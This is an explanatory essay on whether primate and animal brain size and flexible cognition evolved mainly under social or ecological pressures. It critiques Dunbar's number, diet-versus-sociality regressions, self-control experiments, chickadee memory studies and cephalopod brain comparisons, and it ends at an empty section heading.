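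The predicted human group size is sensitive to both the ratio and the slope of the line. Group size rises with the 3.389th power of the ratio, so a human ratio 10% higher would raise the prediction by 38%. Humans also have a higher ratio than any other primate, so the line must be extended beyond the data used to fit it, and the effect of any error in its slope grows with the distance. A line that agreed with Dunbar's at a ratio of 2 but had a slope of 3 would predict 112 people. Dunbar used reduced major axis regression, which gives a steeper line than ordinary least squares whenever the points scatter. He prefers it because ordinary least squares makes the line too flat when both variables contain error. He did not correct for shared descent.

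### How uncertain the number is

*Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations*, a genetics paper that uses Dunbar's figure, gives the figure's 95% interval as 100 to 230. Such an interval can describe uncertainty about where the regression line runs or about where a single new species will fall relative to it. The interval for a single species is always wider, because species sit above and below the line, and it is the relevant one for humans. Dunbar's interval is so narrow that it probably describes only uncertainty about the line.

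Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, estimated the human group size again with more species, two statistical methods and phylogenetic regression throughout. Their 95% intervals appear in brackets:

| Brain measure | Species | Bayesian estimate | Least-squares estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neocortex, allowing for the rest of the brain | 71 | 69 (4 to 292) | 16 (2 to 128) |
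| Neocortex ratio | 71 | 109 (5 to 520) | 42 (5 to 336) |
| Brain weight, allowing for body weight | 142 | 80 (4 to 330) | 24 (3 to 176) |

They consider the Bayesian estimate of 69 the best test of Dunbar's original idea. One variant of that estimate was 134, close to Dunbar's famous figure of about 150, but its interval ran from 7 to 583. Two years earlier, in *Whatever you want*, Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019) had updated Dunbar's model with newer data and a correction for phylogeny. They predicted a group size of 22 for humans, with an interval from 0.000001 to more than 309 million.

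Lindenfors and colleagues add that the regression is fitted to species averages. At best it could predict the average size of a human group, but people usually quote 150 as a maximum.

A better case for 150 comes from counting people's relationships directly. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* collects counts from Christmas card lists, wedding guest lists, phone records and email. The averages range from 78 to 250, with an overall mean of about 154. These counts are some evidence for a typical network size, independent of any primate brain data. But the count depends on what qualifies as a relationship, and Lindenfors and colleagues cite a series of studies that found other numbers. *Why friendship and loneliness affect our health* (2025) still presents about 150 as what the primate regression predicts.

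Losing this prediction does limited damage to the social brain hypothesis, because a relationship between neocortex and group size could hold well among monkeys and still be useless for an animal as unusual as a human. The more serious challenge is to the relationship among the other primates.

### The case for diet

The challenge began with two conflicting findings, which DeCasien describes in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*. One study had found the largest brains in monogamous primates, and another in species where several males and several females live and mate together. Each team took its result as support for the social brain hypothesis. A hypothesis that fits both results doesn't predict which kind of social life is most demanding. The obvious difference between the studies was that they sampled different species, 31 in one and 45 in the other.

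DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, analysed 144 species, controlling for body size and phylogeny. Diet predicted brain size, but none of their social measures did, including group size, social system and mating system. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters of the same body size, perhaps because fruit is harder to find and extract, or because it provides more energy. In the same year, Powell, Isler and Barton also used a phylogenetic regression, on 99 species. According to Grabowski and colleagues, they found effects of diet, home range size and whether a species is active by day or by night on brain size.

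Later work has been less one-sided. In the 83 primates of *Why big brains?*, ecological factors, particularly diet, had the most consistent association with brain size, but there was some support for sociality too. Grabowski and colleagues found that both mattered in 128 species. They also objected that most earlier studies used a model of evolution that in effect assumes a species adapts to a new way of life at once. If a fruit-eating lineage turned to leaves a million years ago and has kept most of its original brain size, a standard regression treats it as a leaf-eater with a large brain, which weakens the estimated link between eating leaves and having a small brain. Grabowski and colleagues instead used a model in which brain size moves gradually towards whatever suits the current way of life, and which reconstructs how long each lineage has lived that way.

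Body mass alone explained about 80% of the variation in brain size. Their best model added a strict leaf diet, mating system and group size, and explained about a third of what remained, or 7% of the total. The individual effects describe what would happen if lineages kept to one way of life for the whole 73 million years of the primate tree:

- Fruit-eaters and other species that don't live on leaves would end up with brains about three times as large, for their body size, if several males and females mated within a group rather than each male visiting females scattered across his range.
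- In species with that group mating system, a leaf diet would cut relative brain size almost in half. The standard error is large, however (a contrast of −0.67 on a logarithmic scale, with an error of 0.54), so the true effect could be close to zero.
- Doubling group size would reduce relative brain size by 2.7%.

The negative effect of group size fits poorly with a hypothesis about the number of relationships. Grabowski and colleagues point out that this effect was estimated after accounting for mating system, and that it came entirely from the lemurs and their relatives. Still, the effect of sociality in this analysis comes from the kind of group, not its size.

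### Which brain measure?

All of these studies controlled for body size, and Shultz and Dunbar object that this changes the question. A hypothesis about information processing concerns how much brain an animal has. Controlling for body size instead tests whether the animal has more brain than is normal for its size, which depends heavily on how much energy is available to it.

Correcting for body size can hide the effect of selection on the brain. Grabowski and colleagues estimate that brain size rises with about the 0.56th power of body mass. Suppose that selection for managing relationships makes a lineage's brain 20% larger, and that its body then grows by 36%, perhaps because a larger animal can feed a larger brain more easily. The expected brain for the larger body is about 19% larger (1.36^0.56 ≈ 1.19). Relative brain size has therefore risen by only about 1%, and an analysis of relative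 size would miss nearly all of the change. Absolute size can mislead in the other direction. If a lineage's body grows fourfold for reasons unconnected with cognition, its brain should roughly double. If large-bodied primates also happen to live in larger groups, brain size and group size will be correlated even if neither caused the other.

Shultz and Dunbar gathered 44 published analyses of primate brains and sorted the results by brain measure. The table gives the number of tests that found a significant relationship:

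| Brain measure | Cognition and complex behaviour | Social life | Ecology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute brain size | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| Neocortex size | 8 of 8 | 4 of 6 | no tests |
| Neocortex ratio | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 5 |
| Relative brain size | 3 of 9 | 7 of 15 | 9 of 20 |

They conclude that sociality and cognition are associated with absolute brain size and the neocortex, while diet is associated with relative brain size. On this view, the social and ecological camps were each right about the measure they used.

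The counts support the link between social life and the neocortex better than they support the claims about ecology. Social measures correlated with the neocortex ratio in every test. Relative brain size, however, correlated with ecological measures about as often as with social ones, in 45% of tests against 47%. The ecological figure is that high because of one pattern, the small brains of leaf-eaters, which appeared in 6 of 7 tests. Home range size, for example, correlated with relative brain size in only 1 of 5. The claim that ecology has little to do with absolute brain size or the neocortex rests on seven tests in total.

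Shultz and Dunbar also combined the studies' p-values. This method can show whether there is probably some relationship but not how strong it is, and it is most reliable when the studies are independent. Many of these studies used the same brain measurements, so a chance pattern in one dataset can look like a finding that several teams have replicated. Shultz and Dunbar acknowledge the problem and advise caution.

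They then reanalysed the data, using Powell and colleagues' figures for ecology because they thought DeCasien and colleagues' diet categories were inconsistent and at odds with other published data. The best model of total brain size included body size, group size and fruit-eating. When they divided the brain, group size was associated with a larger neocortex, and fruit-eating with a smaller neocortex but a larger remainder of the brain. This makes it harder to treat the 2017 results simply as evidence against a social explanation, since ecological data from one of those two studies can also yield a social effect.

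The same paper gives reason to doubt that the behaviours divide neatly into social and ecological ones. Shultz and Dunbar recorded whether each of 129 species showed behaviours such as tool use, innovation, extracting hidden food, deception, coalitions and policing. These tended to occur in the same species, and a single underlying score captured 52% of the variation in the full list of behaviours. The score rose with group size, which explained about 15% of its variation across genera, but was not significantly related to diet breadth. Shultz and Dunbar take this to mean that primates have a general ability that they apply to both kinds of problem. If so, a species' behaviour is weak evidence of which problem its brain evolved to solve.

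*Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* argues that specific brain regions, matched to specific mental operations, are more informative than the whole brain. In an earlier study by the same team, daily travel distance had about ten times the weight of group size in predicting whole-brain size, although that study covered only five species.

### Sixty-three models of the same animals

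Wartel and colleagues showed how much freedom an analyst has even after choosing a brain measure. They took 40 species with complete data and six popular predictors, and ran every possible combination. Each predictor can be in or out, so there are 2⁶ − 1 = 63 models with at least one of them. They fitted all 63 to total brain size and all 63 to neocortex size, always including body weight. Each predictor appears in 32 models for each outcome. The table shows in how many of those it was statistically significant:

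| Predictor | Total brain size | Neocortex size |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit in the diet | 26 | 0 |
| Number of females in the group | 4 | 32 |
| Number of males in the group | 2 | 0 |
| Lifespan | 26 | 6 |
| Age at which females mature | 2 | 11 |
| Rate of innovation | 0 | 0 |

With total brain size as the outcome, the p-value for the number of females ranged from 0.017 to 0.54, depending only on which other predictors the model included. A researcher could have published either value in good faith. Wartel and colleagues conclude that the data do not justify singling out any of these hypotheses as the main explanation.

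That seems right for total brain size, but two of the rows show a clearer pattern than their conclusion suggests. Fruit was significant in most models of the total brain but none of the neocortex, while the number of females was significant in every model of the neocortex but few of the total brain. Shultz and Dunbar found a similar division, and here every model controls for body weight, so the disagreement can't be only about whether to correct for body size. It also matters which tissue researchers measure. In the best-fitting models, with body weight and the other predictors held constant, doubling the number of females was associated with a neocortex about 18% larger and a total brain about 8% larger.

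The stability is limited because all the models use the same 40 species, so an oddity in those species would affect every model. Wartel and colleagues found that changing the data could overturn published results. The effect of fruit was no longer significant when they kept DeCasien and colleagues' brain sizes but pooled the other variables from several sources. When they kept that study's predictors and changed the brain data, group size became significant.

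Part of the reason is that the two main collections of brain sizes measure different things. One records the volumes of brains, and the other records the space inside skulls, which is typically 5–10% larger than the brain itself. There are far more skulls, which is how DeCasien and colleagues could include so many species. But skull collections often take body weights from a different population, and populations of one species can differ in weight by up to 50%. That would make estimates of relative brain size in particular less accurate. Researchers have to choose between a large sample of cruder measurements and a small sample of better ones. So far, results favoring the social explanation have tended to come from the better measurements, and results favoring diet from the larger samples.

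### Bodies, brains and predators

Relative brain size is also misleading if changes in brain size lag behind changes in body size, as they seem to in carnivores. In 1999, Robert Deaner and Charles Nunn tested for such a lag in primates and found no sign of it. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, tested for a lag again using the same brain data and newer genetic estimates of when species diverged.

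The test compares pairs of living species and calculates whether the larger-bodied species in each pair has a bigger or smaller brain than the difference in body size predicts. If changes in brain size lag behind changes in body size, the larger species should have a smaller brain than expected in pairs that split recently, and the gap should close in older pairs. With the old dates for the splits, Dunbar found no trend, as Deaner and Nunn had. With the new dates, he found a modest trend, and time since the split explained about 20% of the variation across 25 pairs.

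He also argues that in monkeys and apes the brain catches up and then becomes larger than expected. This argument depends on sorting the pairs into five clusters by how far each lay above or below a sloping line, then fitting a new line to each cluster that had enough pairs. The correlations within clusters averaged 0.93. But this procedure cuts the graph into strips parallel to the original line, and points in a narrow strip will fall close to a line even if the full scatter is random. The high correlations therefore add little to the modest trend in the full data.

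Dunbar's explanation for the larger brains is predation. A primate that moves into more dangerous country can protect itself by growing a larger body or by living in a larger group. Those that chose larger groups needed larger brains to hold them together, and needed a richer diet to feed those brains. Three results support this account:

- Pairs in which one species lives more on the ground than the other had different relative brain sizes from pairs that live alike. Dunbar uses life on the ground as a measure of danger, because there are fewer trees to escape into.
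- Differences in group size within pairs went with differences in relative brain size, with a correlation of 0.61. Deaner and Nunn had found no such relationship with older figures for group size.
- Species with larger brains for their bodies ate more fruit, with a correlation of 0.42.

The correlation with group size is the most important of these results for the wider dispute because it concerns relative brain size, the measure on which the social brain hypothesis had done worst. But the sample is small, and living on the ground is only a rough proxy for predation risk. Ground-dwelling primates also differ from tree-dwelling ones in what they eat and how far they walk, so the first result could just as easily reflect foraging as predation. The lag analysis, which suggests that bodies changed before brains, is also in some tension with Dunbar's causal analysis, in which larger groups select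 for larger brains and larger brains then select for larger bodies. Dunbar suggests that an early increase in body size may have supplied spare energy for later brain growth, which is possible, but the data do not test this.

If Dunbar is right, the ultimate pressure was predation, which is ecological because predators belong to other species. On his account, primates responded by living in groups, which created social complexity. Whether social life was the "main driver" therefore depends on whether the term means the pressure that started the process or the task that the extra brain tissue performed.

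### What the regressions can show about cause

Regressions across species can rule out some simple claims. One is that group size is the general cause of large brains in primates, which would require it to predict brain size throughout the order. Among lemurs and their relatives, Grabowski and colleagues found that doubling group size was associated with a 17% reduction in relative brain size over the span of the evolutionary tree, and Dunbar accepts that the social brain relationship is weak in these animals. Another is that fruit explains every part of the brain, since it consistently failed to predict the neocortex in Wartel and colleagues' models.

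Regressions are much weaker evidence of which way an influence ran. In 1992, Dunbar treated neocortex size as a constraint on group size, with groups growing up to that limit. In 2026, he treated group size as the pressure that enlarged the brain. The same correlation fits both accounts. The link between eating fruit and brain size is ambiguous in the same way, because finding fruit may have selected for larger brains, or brains that grew for some other reason may have needed the energy from fruit.

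Adding variables does not necessarily establish the direction of causation. Dunbar found that brain size was related to both body size and group size, which had no direct relationship with each other. He tested the possible causal orders, and only the one running from group size to brain size to body size was statistically significant. But the reverse order would produce the same pattern of correlations, and so would brain size influencing the other two, so a lower p-value for one of them is not good evidence about direction.

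Evidence about timing is more useful, since a cause cannot come after its effect. Shultz and Dunbar point out that stable groups appeared when primates changed from being active at night to being active by day, whereas tool use and extracting hidden food are found in a few lineages, most of them fairly recent. This counts against the idea that clever foraging techniques came first and made large groups possible. It doesn't count against fruit-eating as a cause, because Grabowski and colleagues think the common ancestor of tarsiers, monkeys and apes probably already ate fruit, so fruit-eating may be as old as group living or older.

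Even good dates would leave too few independent events to compare. One of the largest upward changes in Grabowski and colleagues' reconstruction came early, after the ancestors of monkeys and apes had split from those of tarsiers, and it coincided with a change in mating system. If daytime activity, stable groups and faster brain growth all began around then, living monkeys and apes inherited them together. Measuring another hundred monkeys would give a better estimate of how brains vary today, but there would still be only one such event from which to judge what started the growth.

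## Ecological intelligence: finding, extracting and remembering food

It is hard to separate the effects of diet and social life by comparing whole brains, partly because we can't tell from total brain size what the extra tissue does. Another approach is to identify the problems a particular kind of food poses and test whether animals that face them are better at the skills needed to solve them. The ecological intelligence hypothesis covers at least three such problems: keeping track of scattered fruit, getting at hidden or defended food, and coping with changing seasons or new habitats. Each calls for different abilities, so evidence about one may tell us little about the others.

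### Fruit, shells and winters

The argument from fruit goes back to around 1980. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* recounts that Clutton-Brock and Harvey found that primates' relative brain size varied with diet and with the size of the home range, the area an animal normally covers. Milton compared spider monkeys and howler monkeys, both from South and Central America. According to Ashton, Thornton and Ridley (2018) in *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis*, spider monkeys, which live mainly on fruit that is short-lived and hard to predict, have larger brains for their size than howler monkeys, which eat leaves, a food found everywhere.

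Eating fruit may favour memory because fruit is patchy but lasts long enough for a monkey's last visit to a tree to help it choose where to go next. Suppose a monkey can visit one of ten trees each day, and two of the ten have fruit at any time. If it picks at random, it eats on 20% of days. But if a tree with fruit today has a 90% chance of still having fruit tomorrow, a monkey that returns to the last tree where it ate, and searches at random only after a failure, eats on about two days in three. Memory would not help if every tree had food, as with leaves, or if each crop lasted a single day and appeared at random.

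Ashton and colleagues cite field studies suggesting that grey-cheeked mangabeys, an African monkey, use how ripe the fruit was on earlier visits and what the weather has been like since to roughly predict which trees are worth revisiting.

Extraction is a different problem, because the difficulty is the chain of actions between finding food and eating it. Parker and Gibson argued in 1977 that extraction was a cause of intelligence. It should select for skilled hands, patience and some grasp of physical cause and effect. It may also explain why primates that handle objects in more complex ways had larger brains in one comparison mentioned in the cephalopod paper. But a long chain of actions need not involve planning. Leadbeater and Thornton describe an argument by Lind and Jon-And that chimpanzees hammering nuts, and gulls opening crisp bags, could learn each step separately. On this account,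 the bag becomes rewarding because food has followed it, so the gull needs no representation of the whole sequence. Extraction with tools is also rare. Observers have seen only a few wild primates, such as chimpanzees, orangutans and capuchins, forage with tools.

The cognitive buffer hypothesis holds that large brains evolved because they let animals adjust their behaviour when conditions vary. An animal that eats insects in summer and must find other food in winter benefits from learning quickly, trying new techniques and dropping habits that have stopped working. Of the three ecological arguments, this one comes closest to predicting general flexibility, because the animal can't know in advance what problem it will face next. Most of the supporting evidence comes from birds. In a comparison of 1,200 species that Ashton and colleagues cite, larger-brained birds were more likely to live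 in more variable environments, and other studies found that they were more successful at establishing themselves in new places.

Birds can also escape a bad season by migrating. Migrants have better long-term spatial memory than resident birds, but the same comparison of 1,200 species found that migrants have smaller brains for their body size. A changing climate can therefore select for memory of a long route in one species and for versatility in another.

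### Diets that demand intelligence and diets that pay for it

Fruit-eaters could have larger brains because fruit is hard to find or because it is rich food. *Dietary quality and encephalization in platyrrhine primates* (2012) describes the best-known version of the second idea, the expensive-tissue hypothesis. Brains take a lot of energy to build and run, and the hypothesis holds that primates, especially humans, could support larger ones by shrinking the gut, which also uses a lot of energy. An easily digested diet makes a smaller gut possible. This removes a limit on brain size but doesn't explain why a bigger brain would be useful. The benefit could come from finding food, managing relationships or something else.

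If intelligence evolved to solve the problems of getting food, animals should be good at whatever their food requires, even where food is poor, whereas if diet only supplied the energy for intelligence, better-fed lineages should tend to have larger brains regardless of what problems their food poses.

*Foraging Cognition* (Rosati, 2017) compares marmosets and tamarins, two groups of small South American monkeys. Marmosets gouge holes in trees and wait for sap, while tamarins travel farther for insects and scattered fruit. In experiments, common marmosets were more willing to wait for a better reward, and cotton-top tamarins were more willing to walk farther for one. Each species was more willing to do what its diet requires, which fits the idea that diets shape particular abilities. If one species simply had greater general cognitive ability, it should have done better on both tests.

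The genetic evidence is harder to assign to either side. Teja and colleagues (2025), whose work Leadbeater and Thornton summarise, looked for genes linked to both diet and brain size across 50 primates. Many of the genes they found are involved in nervous system development or metabolism. They then used phylogenetic path analysis, which compares possible causal chains while accounting for shared descent. Their results favoured a chain in which changes in diet quality strengthened selection on the genes that drive changes in relative brain size.

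This helps address whether diet changed before brains or brains before diet, which ordinary regressions leave open. But Teja and colleagues propose a loop that includes both accounts, in which cleverer animals find better food and better food supports larger brains. Richer food would intensify selection on brain genes even if the animals used their larger brains only for social life. In the same journal issue, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles raise wider doubts about inferring causes from comparisons of living species, because a third variable may drive both traits and a trait may have evolved for something other than its present use.

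### Thirty-six species and a transparent tube

In 2014 MacLean and colleagues published the largest direct test of a mental ability across species up to that time. Beran, in *The comparative science of “self-control”*, gives the scale as 567 animals from 36 species. Each species did one or both of two tasks:

- In the A-not-B task, an animal learned that food was always in one place. The experimenter then moved the food to another place in full view, and the animal had to search there instead of going back to the old one.
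- In the cylinder task, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swapped it for a transparent one, and the animal had to keep going round to the end when it could see the food straight ahead.

Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, much better than brain size relative to body size. Among the 23 primate species, after allowing for shared descent, the main social or ecological predictor was dietary breadth, the number of different foods a species eats. Group size did not predict performance. Rosati adds that a study of carnivores found a similar result.

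This result is a problem for the view that social life produced a general-purpose intelligence, since holding back an impulse should be useful in a group full of dominant rivals. But the result may not concern self-control. Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025), in *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, follow Beran in using that term only when an animal gives up one option to get another that it prefers. An animal reaching round a tube gives up nothing, so Beran denied that the study shows how self-control evolved.

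Brain volume is also a poor guide outside mammals. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* found that these birds match great apes at stopping an unhelpful movement, despite having much smaller brains.

A more direct challenge came from the social camp. Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, argued that the two tasks measure different things, and reanalysed the primate scores by principal components analysis. This method sorts variables into clusters that rise and fall together. A loading near 1 means that a variable belongs strongly to a cluster. For the 14 primates with data on both tasks, the loadings were:

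| Variable | Cluster containing group size | Cluster containing diet |
|---|---|---|
| A-not-B score | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Cylinder score | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Group size | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Distance travelled per day | 0.92 | −0.09 |
| Fruit, as a share of the diet | −0.16 | 0.93 |

Dunbar and Shultz conclude that the A-not-B task measures an ability that holds groups together, because animals must sometimes stop feeding to stay with the others. They conclude that the cylinder task measures an understanding of physical causes, which is useful for handling food.

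The reanalysis has two weaknesses. It replaced dietary breadth with the percentage of fruit in the diet, which is a different measure. Ruffed lemurs, for example, get over 90% of their food from fruit, so they rank near the top on fruit percentage however varied their diet is. Dunbar and Shultz also did not correct for shared descent, arguing that earlier analyses had found it made no difference. Rosati warns that close relatives often perform alike on tests of executive control, the ability to override automatic responses. In these data, monkeys and apes beat chance on A-not-B and lemurs didn't. If lemurs also tend to live in smaller groups, the ancient split between them and the monkeys and apes could account for much of the association with group size. Dunbar and Shultz averaged species within each genus as a check, but this would not remove the effect of such an old split. Their evidence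 that the two tasks differ is stronger than their evidence that one of them is social.

Dietary breadth may also be a poor measure of how much self-control an animal needs to feed itself. An impulsive animal that tries whatever catches its eye could end up with a broad diet, so breadth might reflect good self-control in some species and a lack of it in others.

Loyant and colleagues reviewed 143 papers and found that many common measures of inhibition in animals have doubtful validity and reliability, and that researchers often rely on a single task. The cylinder task and its variants were the most common. An association between species' average scores on one such task and a crude measure of diet is therefore weak evidence for an account of how minds evolved.

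### Chickadees and the winter

Selection on a cognitive ability requires individuals to differ in it, offspring to inherit some of the difference, and the better performers to survive or breed more. Few studies have shown all three for any ability. The main exception is the work of Vladimir Pravosudov and his colleagues on chickadees, small North American birds that store food and may die in winter if they forget where it is. *Demonstrating the reproductive consequences of cognition* (Healy, 2025) treats food storing as a leading example of research on cognition in the wild, and stresses that tests should match the problems an animal faces there.

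Pravosudov's team compared birds living where winters differ in severity. Ashton and colleagues list ten studies of chickadees at different altitudes. In nine, birds from higher altitudes had better spatial memory or a more developed hippocampus, the part of the brain most involved in remembering places. In one of the nine, they were also more efficient at recovering stored food. Six of the nine measured only anatomy. The tenth study tested spatial memory and reversal learning, in which an animal must unlearn a rule after the experimenter changes it, and found either no effect or a negative one.

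Differences between populations could arise without selection, for example if using memory more makes the hippocampus grow. Other findings make selection a more likely explanation. Leadbeater and Thornton report that variation in spatial learning is heritable and strongly linked to fitness. Pull, Petkova and colleagues (2022), in *Ecology dictates the value of memory for foraging bees*, note that where winters are harsh, birds that score better on a longer-term memory task are more likely to survive until spring. In 2024, Welklin and colleagues linked spatial ability in food-storing chickadees to longevity.

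A standard formula in genetics shows how fast such selection could work. The change in a trait per generation, $R$, is the heritability $h^2$ times the selection differential $S$, which is how far the parents' average lies above that of the whole population:

$$R = h^2 S$$

For illustration, if the heritability of memory were 0.3 and the birds that survived the winter to breed averaged 0.2 standard deviations above their generation's mean, memory would improve by 0.06 standard deviations per generation, or a full standard deviation in about 17 generations. Modest differences in survival would be enough to separate mountain birds from valley birds in far less time than primate brains took to diverge.

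The chickadees are also evidence on whether finding food requires intelligence or food supplies the energy for it. High-altitude birds have more developed hippocampi where winter is hardest, so a rich diet is an unlikely explanation. But Pull and colleagues tested bumblebees' short-term memory within a patch of flowers and found that those with good memory did best when food was plentiful. They suggest that longer-term memory may be more useful when food is sparse, because it can guide an animal back to distant places. Both results support the idea that ecology determines how useful memory is, but they also show that this depends on the kind of memory.

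### Narrow skills or general flexibility

The main weakness of the ecological hypothesis as an account of flexible cognition is that its best evidence concerns spatial memory, and an animal can have an excellent memory for places without being versatile in anything else. The one chickadee study in Ashton and colleagues' list that tested reversal learning found no advantage for birds from higher altitudes. Improvements can be narrow even within memory. In *Heliconius* butterflies, long-term memory improved for sights but not for smells. Remembering thousands of food stores does give a bird some cognitive flexibility, but only in choosing where to go.

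Rosati replies that finding food is only part of foraging. An animal must also compare options, such as a small meal now or a larger one later, or a safe choice or a gamble. It must resist taking the nearest food and abandon methods that no longer work. She groups these abilities into spatial memory, decisions about value and executive control, and argues that all three vary with diet among primates.

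She mainly compares chimpanzees and bonobos, each other's closest living relatives. Chimpanzees rely more on scattered fruit, travel farther between patches and hunt more. They also use tools to get food, which nobody has seen wild bonobos do. In African sanctuaries, experimenters hid food in a large outdoor area and let the apes search for it after a delay, and chimpanzees remembered the locations more accurately. Chimpanzees were also more likely to wait a minute or two for three pieces of food instead of taking one immediately, and more willing to give up a guaranteed middling food for an even chance of a very good or a poor one.

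These results fit the ecological hypothesis, but two species give only one comparison, however many tasks the experimenters run. Chimpanzees are also more intensely aggressive than bonobos, and bonobos are more tolerant, so any cognitive difference between them could come from ecology, social life or something else. Comparing more independent pairs of species helps. Rosati reports better spatial memory in chimpanzees than in bonobos, in golden lion tamarins than in Wied's marmosets, and in ruffed lemurs than in leaf-eating sifakas, all as the ecological hypothesis predicts. If each pair were equally likely to go either way, all three would match the prediction by chance one time in eight.

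Wider surveys partly support this pattern. Across 13 primate species, those with larger home ranges waited longer for a bigger reward, while social complexity did not predict patience. However, home range correlated with body size in that sample, so either could explain the result. In *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots*, African grey parrots, which eat many kinds of food, outperformed macaws that specialise in hard seeds or palm fruit. This is not the result expected if specialised feeding on difficult foods explains patience.

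Lemurs offer the clearest evidence that different pressures act on different skills, because their diets and social lives vary fairly independently. Rosati's comparison includes these four:

| Lemur | Diet | Spatial memory and motor control | Judging what another can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruffed | Almost all fruit | High | Low |
| Ring-tailed | Mixed | Intermediate | High |
| Mongoose | Mixed | Intermediate | Intermediate |
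| Coquerel's sifaka | Leaves | Low | Intermediate |

Ring-tailed lemurs, which live in large groups with complex hierarchies, are the best of the four at judging what another can see but only middling at the foraging skills. Rosati concludes that social life shapes social abilities and diet shapes foraging abilities, a pattern biologists call mosaic evolution. Dunbar and Shultz doubt that we can learn much about monkeys and apes from lemurs. They point out that four lemur species scored near chance on A-not-B and reversal learning in a study that its researchers took as support for the ecological explanation. They would expect foraging to shape the skills of animals with limited social abilities, and they see the growth of monkey and ape brains as a separate question.

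Even if Rosati is right about each skill, a mosaic of skills is not general flexibility. Better evidence that foraging can select for flexibility itself comes from reversal learning in lizards. *Foraging Ecology Predicts Learning Performance in Insectivorous Bats* describes closely related lizards that either search actively for prey or sit and wait for it. Both kinds learned equally well, but the active hunters did better when the experimenters reversed a visual rule. Voles with specialised diets in simpler habitats were also less flexible than voles with broader diets in more complex habitats, and they learned more slowly.

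However, diet and social life aren't always linked to separate cognitive abilities. Ashton and colleagues found that wild Australian magpies from larger groups did better on tests of inhibition, reversal learning and spatial memory, all abilities that Rosati attributes to foraging.

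## Animals in which social life and foraging demands come apart

Social and foraging demands often rise together. Young magpies in a large group, for example, have more companions to keep track of, but they may also see adults find food in more ways. Animals that face high demands of one kind and low demands of the other provide a clearer test. If social life is the main cause of flexible cognition, solitary animals should have small brains and rigid behaviour however hard their food is to get. If foraging is the main cause, group size should make little difference among animals that feed in the same way.

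### Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish

Cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) have some of the largest brains of any invertebrates relative to body size. Many adjust their camouflage to whatever animal is nearby, and the common octopus uses tools, solves problems and navigates. The last ancestor they share with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago, so their intelligence evolved separately from ours. It also evolved with little social life. Most live alone, give their young little or no care and die after breeding once. Biologists have recorded cannibalism in 21 of the 79 species whose adult brains they have measured, and have little information on the rest.

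Basava and colleagues compared 79 cephalopod species in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026). Before analysing the data, they registered predictions from a formal model in which animals that learn alone evolve larger brains where learning can gain them more food. They then searched 3,933 papers for information about each species.

They measured brain size as the volume of the whole central nervous system, and body size as the length of the mantle, the muscular sac that holds the organs. They classed species as benthic if they live on or near the seafloor and pelagic if they live mainly in open water. Seafloor and shallow habitats generally have more food and more kinds of animal than open or deep water, so they treated these habitats as ecologically richer. They also sorted species into three social categories: solitary species, which avoid their own kind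 except to mate; tolerant species, which sometimes gather or put up with neighbours; and gregarious species, which form schools. The main analysis merged the 11 tolerant species with the solitary ones.

The table shows the main estimates, in standard deviations of the logarithm of brain size, adjusted for body size and shared descent. For variables measured on a scale, such as depth, the estimate is the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase.

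| Predictor | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Seafloor rather than open water | 0.58 | 0.08 to 1.07 |
| Shallowest depth recorded | −0.17 | −0.28 to −0.04 |
| Range of latitude | −0.18 | −0.34 to −0.01 |
| Number of kinds of prey | 0.02 | −0.20 to 0.25 |
| Number of kinds of predator | 0.08 | −0.11 to 0.27 |
| Schooling rather than solitary | −0.26 | −0.60 to 0.17 |

Seafloor species had larger brains, and so did species that live in shallower water. Basava and colleagues estimated the habitat effect at about two-thirds of the effect of body length. This somewhat overstates habitat's relative effect, because the habitat figure covers the variable's whole range, from open water to the seafloor, while the length figure covers only one standard deviation. The number of kinds of prey made no detectable difference to brain size, and species spread over a wider range of latitudes had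 slightly smaller brains, which the cognitive buffer hypothesis would not predict.

Schooling species did not have larger brains than solitary ones. The interval is wide enough to allow a modest advantage, though, and the result is not good evidence that schooling species have smaller brains. None of the octopuses and their close relatives school, so the researchers also ran the comparison within the 54 squid and cuttlefish species. The estimate was −0.24, with an interval from −0.76 to 0.25. When they separated out the 11 tolerant species, those had the largest brains for their size (0.37, interval −0.02 to 0.79). This group includes both species that pair up in the wild and species that merely tolerate company in a tank, so the result is only a hint that mild sociability and a large brain can go together.

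The 79 species are only about a tenth of the roughly 820 living cephalopods, and most of the brain sizes each come from a single animal. The researchers knew the habitat, depth and social category of all 79, but had to estimate other values, including nearly a third of the figures on diet breadth, from each species' body size, other traits and relatives. When they dropped the species with missing values instead, the results didn't contradict the main analysis.

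The data are less informative about flexible behaviour than about brains. Basava and colleagues predicted that larger-brained species would have more ways of hunting and of defending themselves, but found no such link (estimates of −0.06 and −0.04, with intervals extending well to both sides of zero). The records may be too patchy to reveal one. For the better-documented learning abilities, they had data on only seven or eight species. Brain volume is also a rough measure here because so much of the brain serves vision. In the measurements they used, the optic lobes made up about 55% of the nervous tissue in a common octopus and about 75% in one species of cuttlefish.

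Basava and colleagues decline to draw a causal conclusion. Complex habitats may have selected for larger brains, but larger brains may instead have let some lineages move into complex habitats, or habitat may be linked to another trait that evolves with the brain. The seafloor also offers both harder problems and more energy, so the study, like the fruit studies, does not show whether habitat enlarged the brain by demanding intelligence or by supplying the energy a larger brain needs.

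Cephalopods evolved large brains and flexible behaviour without stable groups, long-term relationships or parents to learn from, so complex social life is not necessary for either. Social life may still have driven cognition in other lineages. The cephalopod case also does not show that only passive features of the environment matter, since an octopus has to deal with predators and prey that respond to what it does.

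### Hyenas, puzzle boxes and other mixed results

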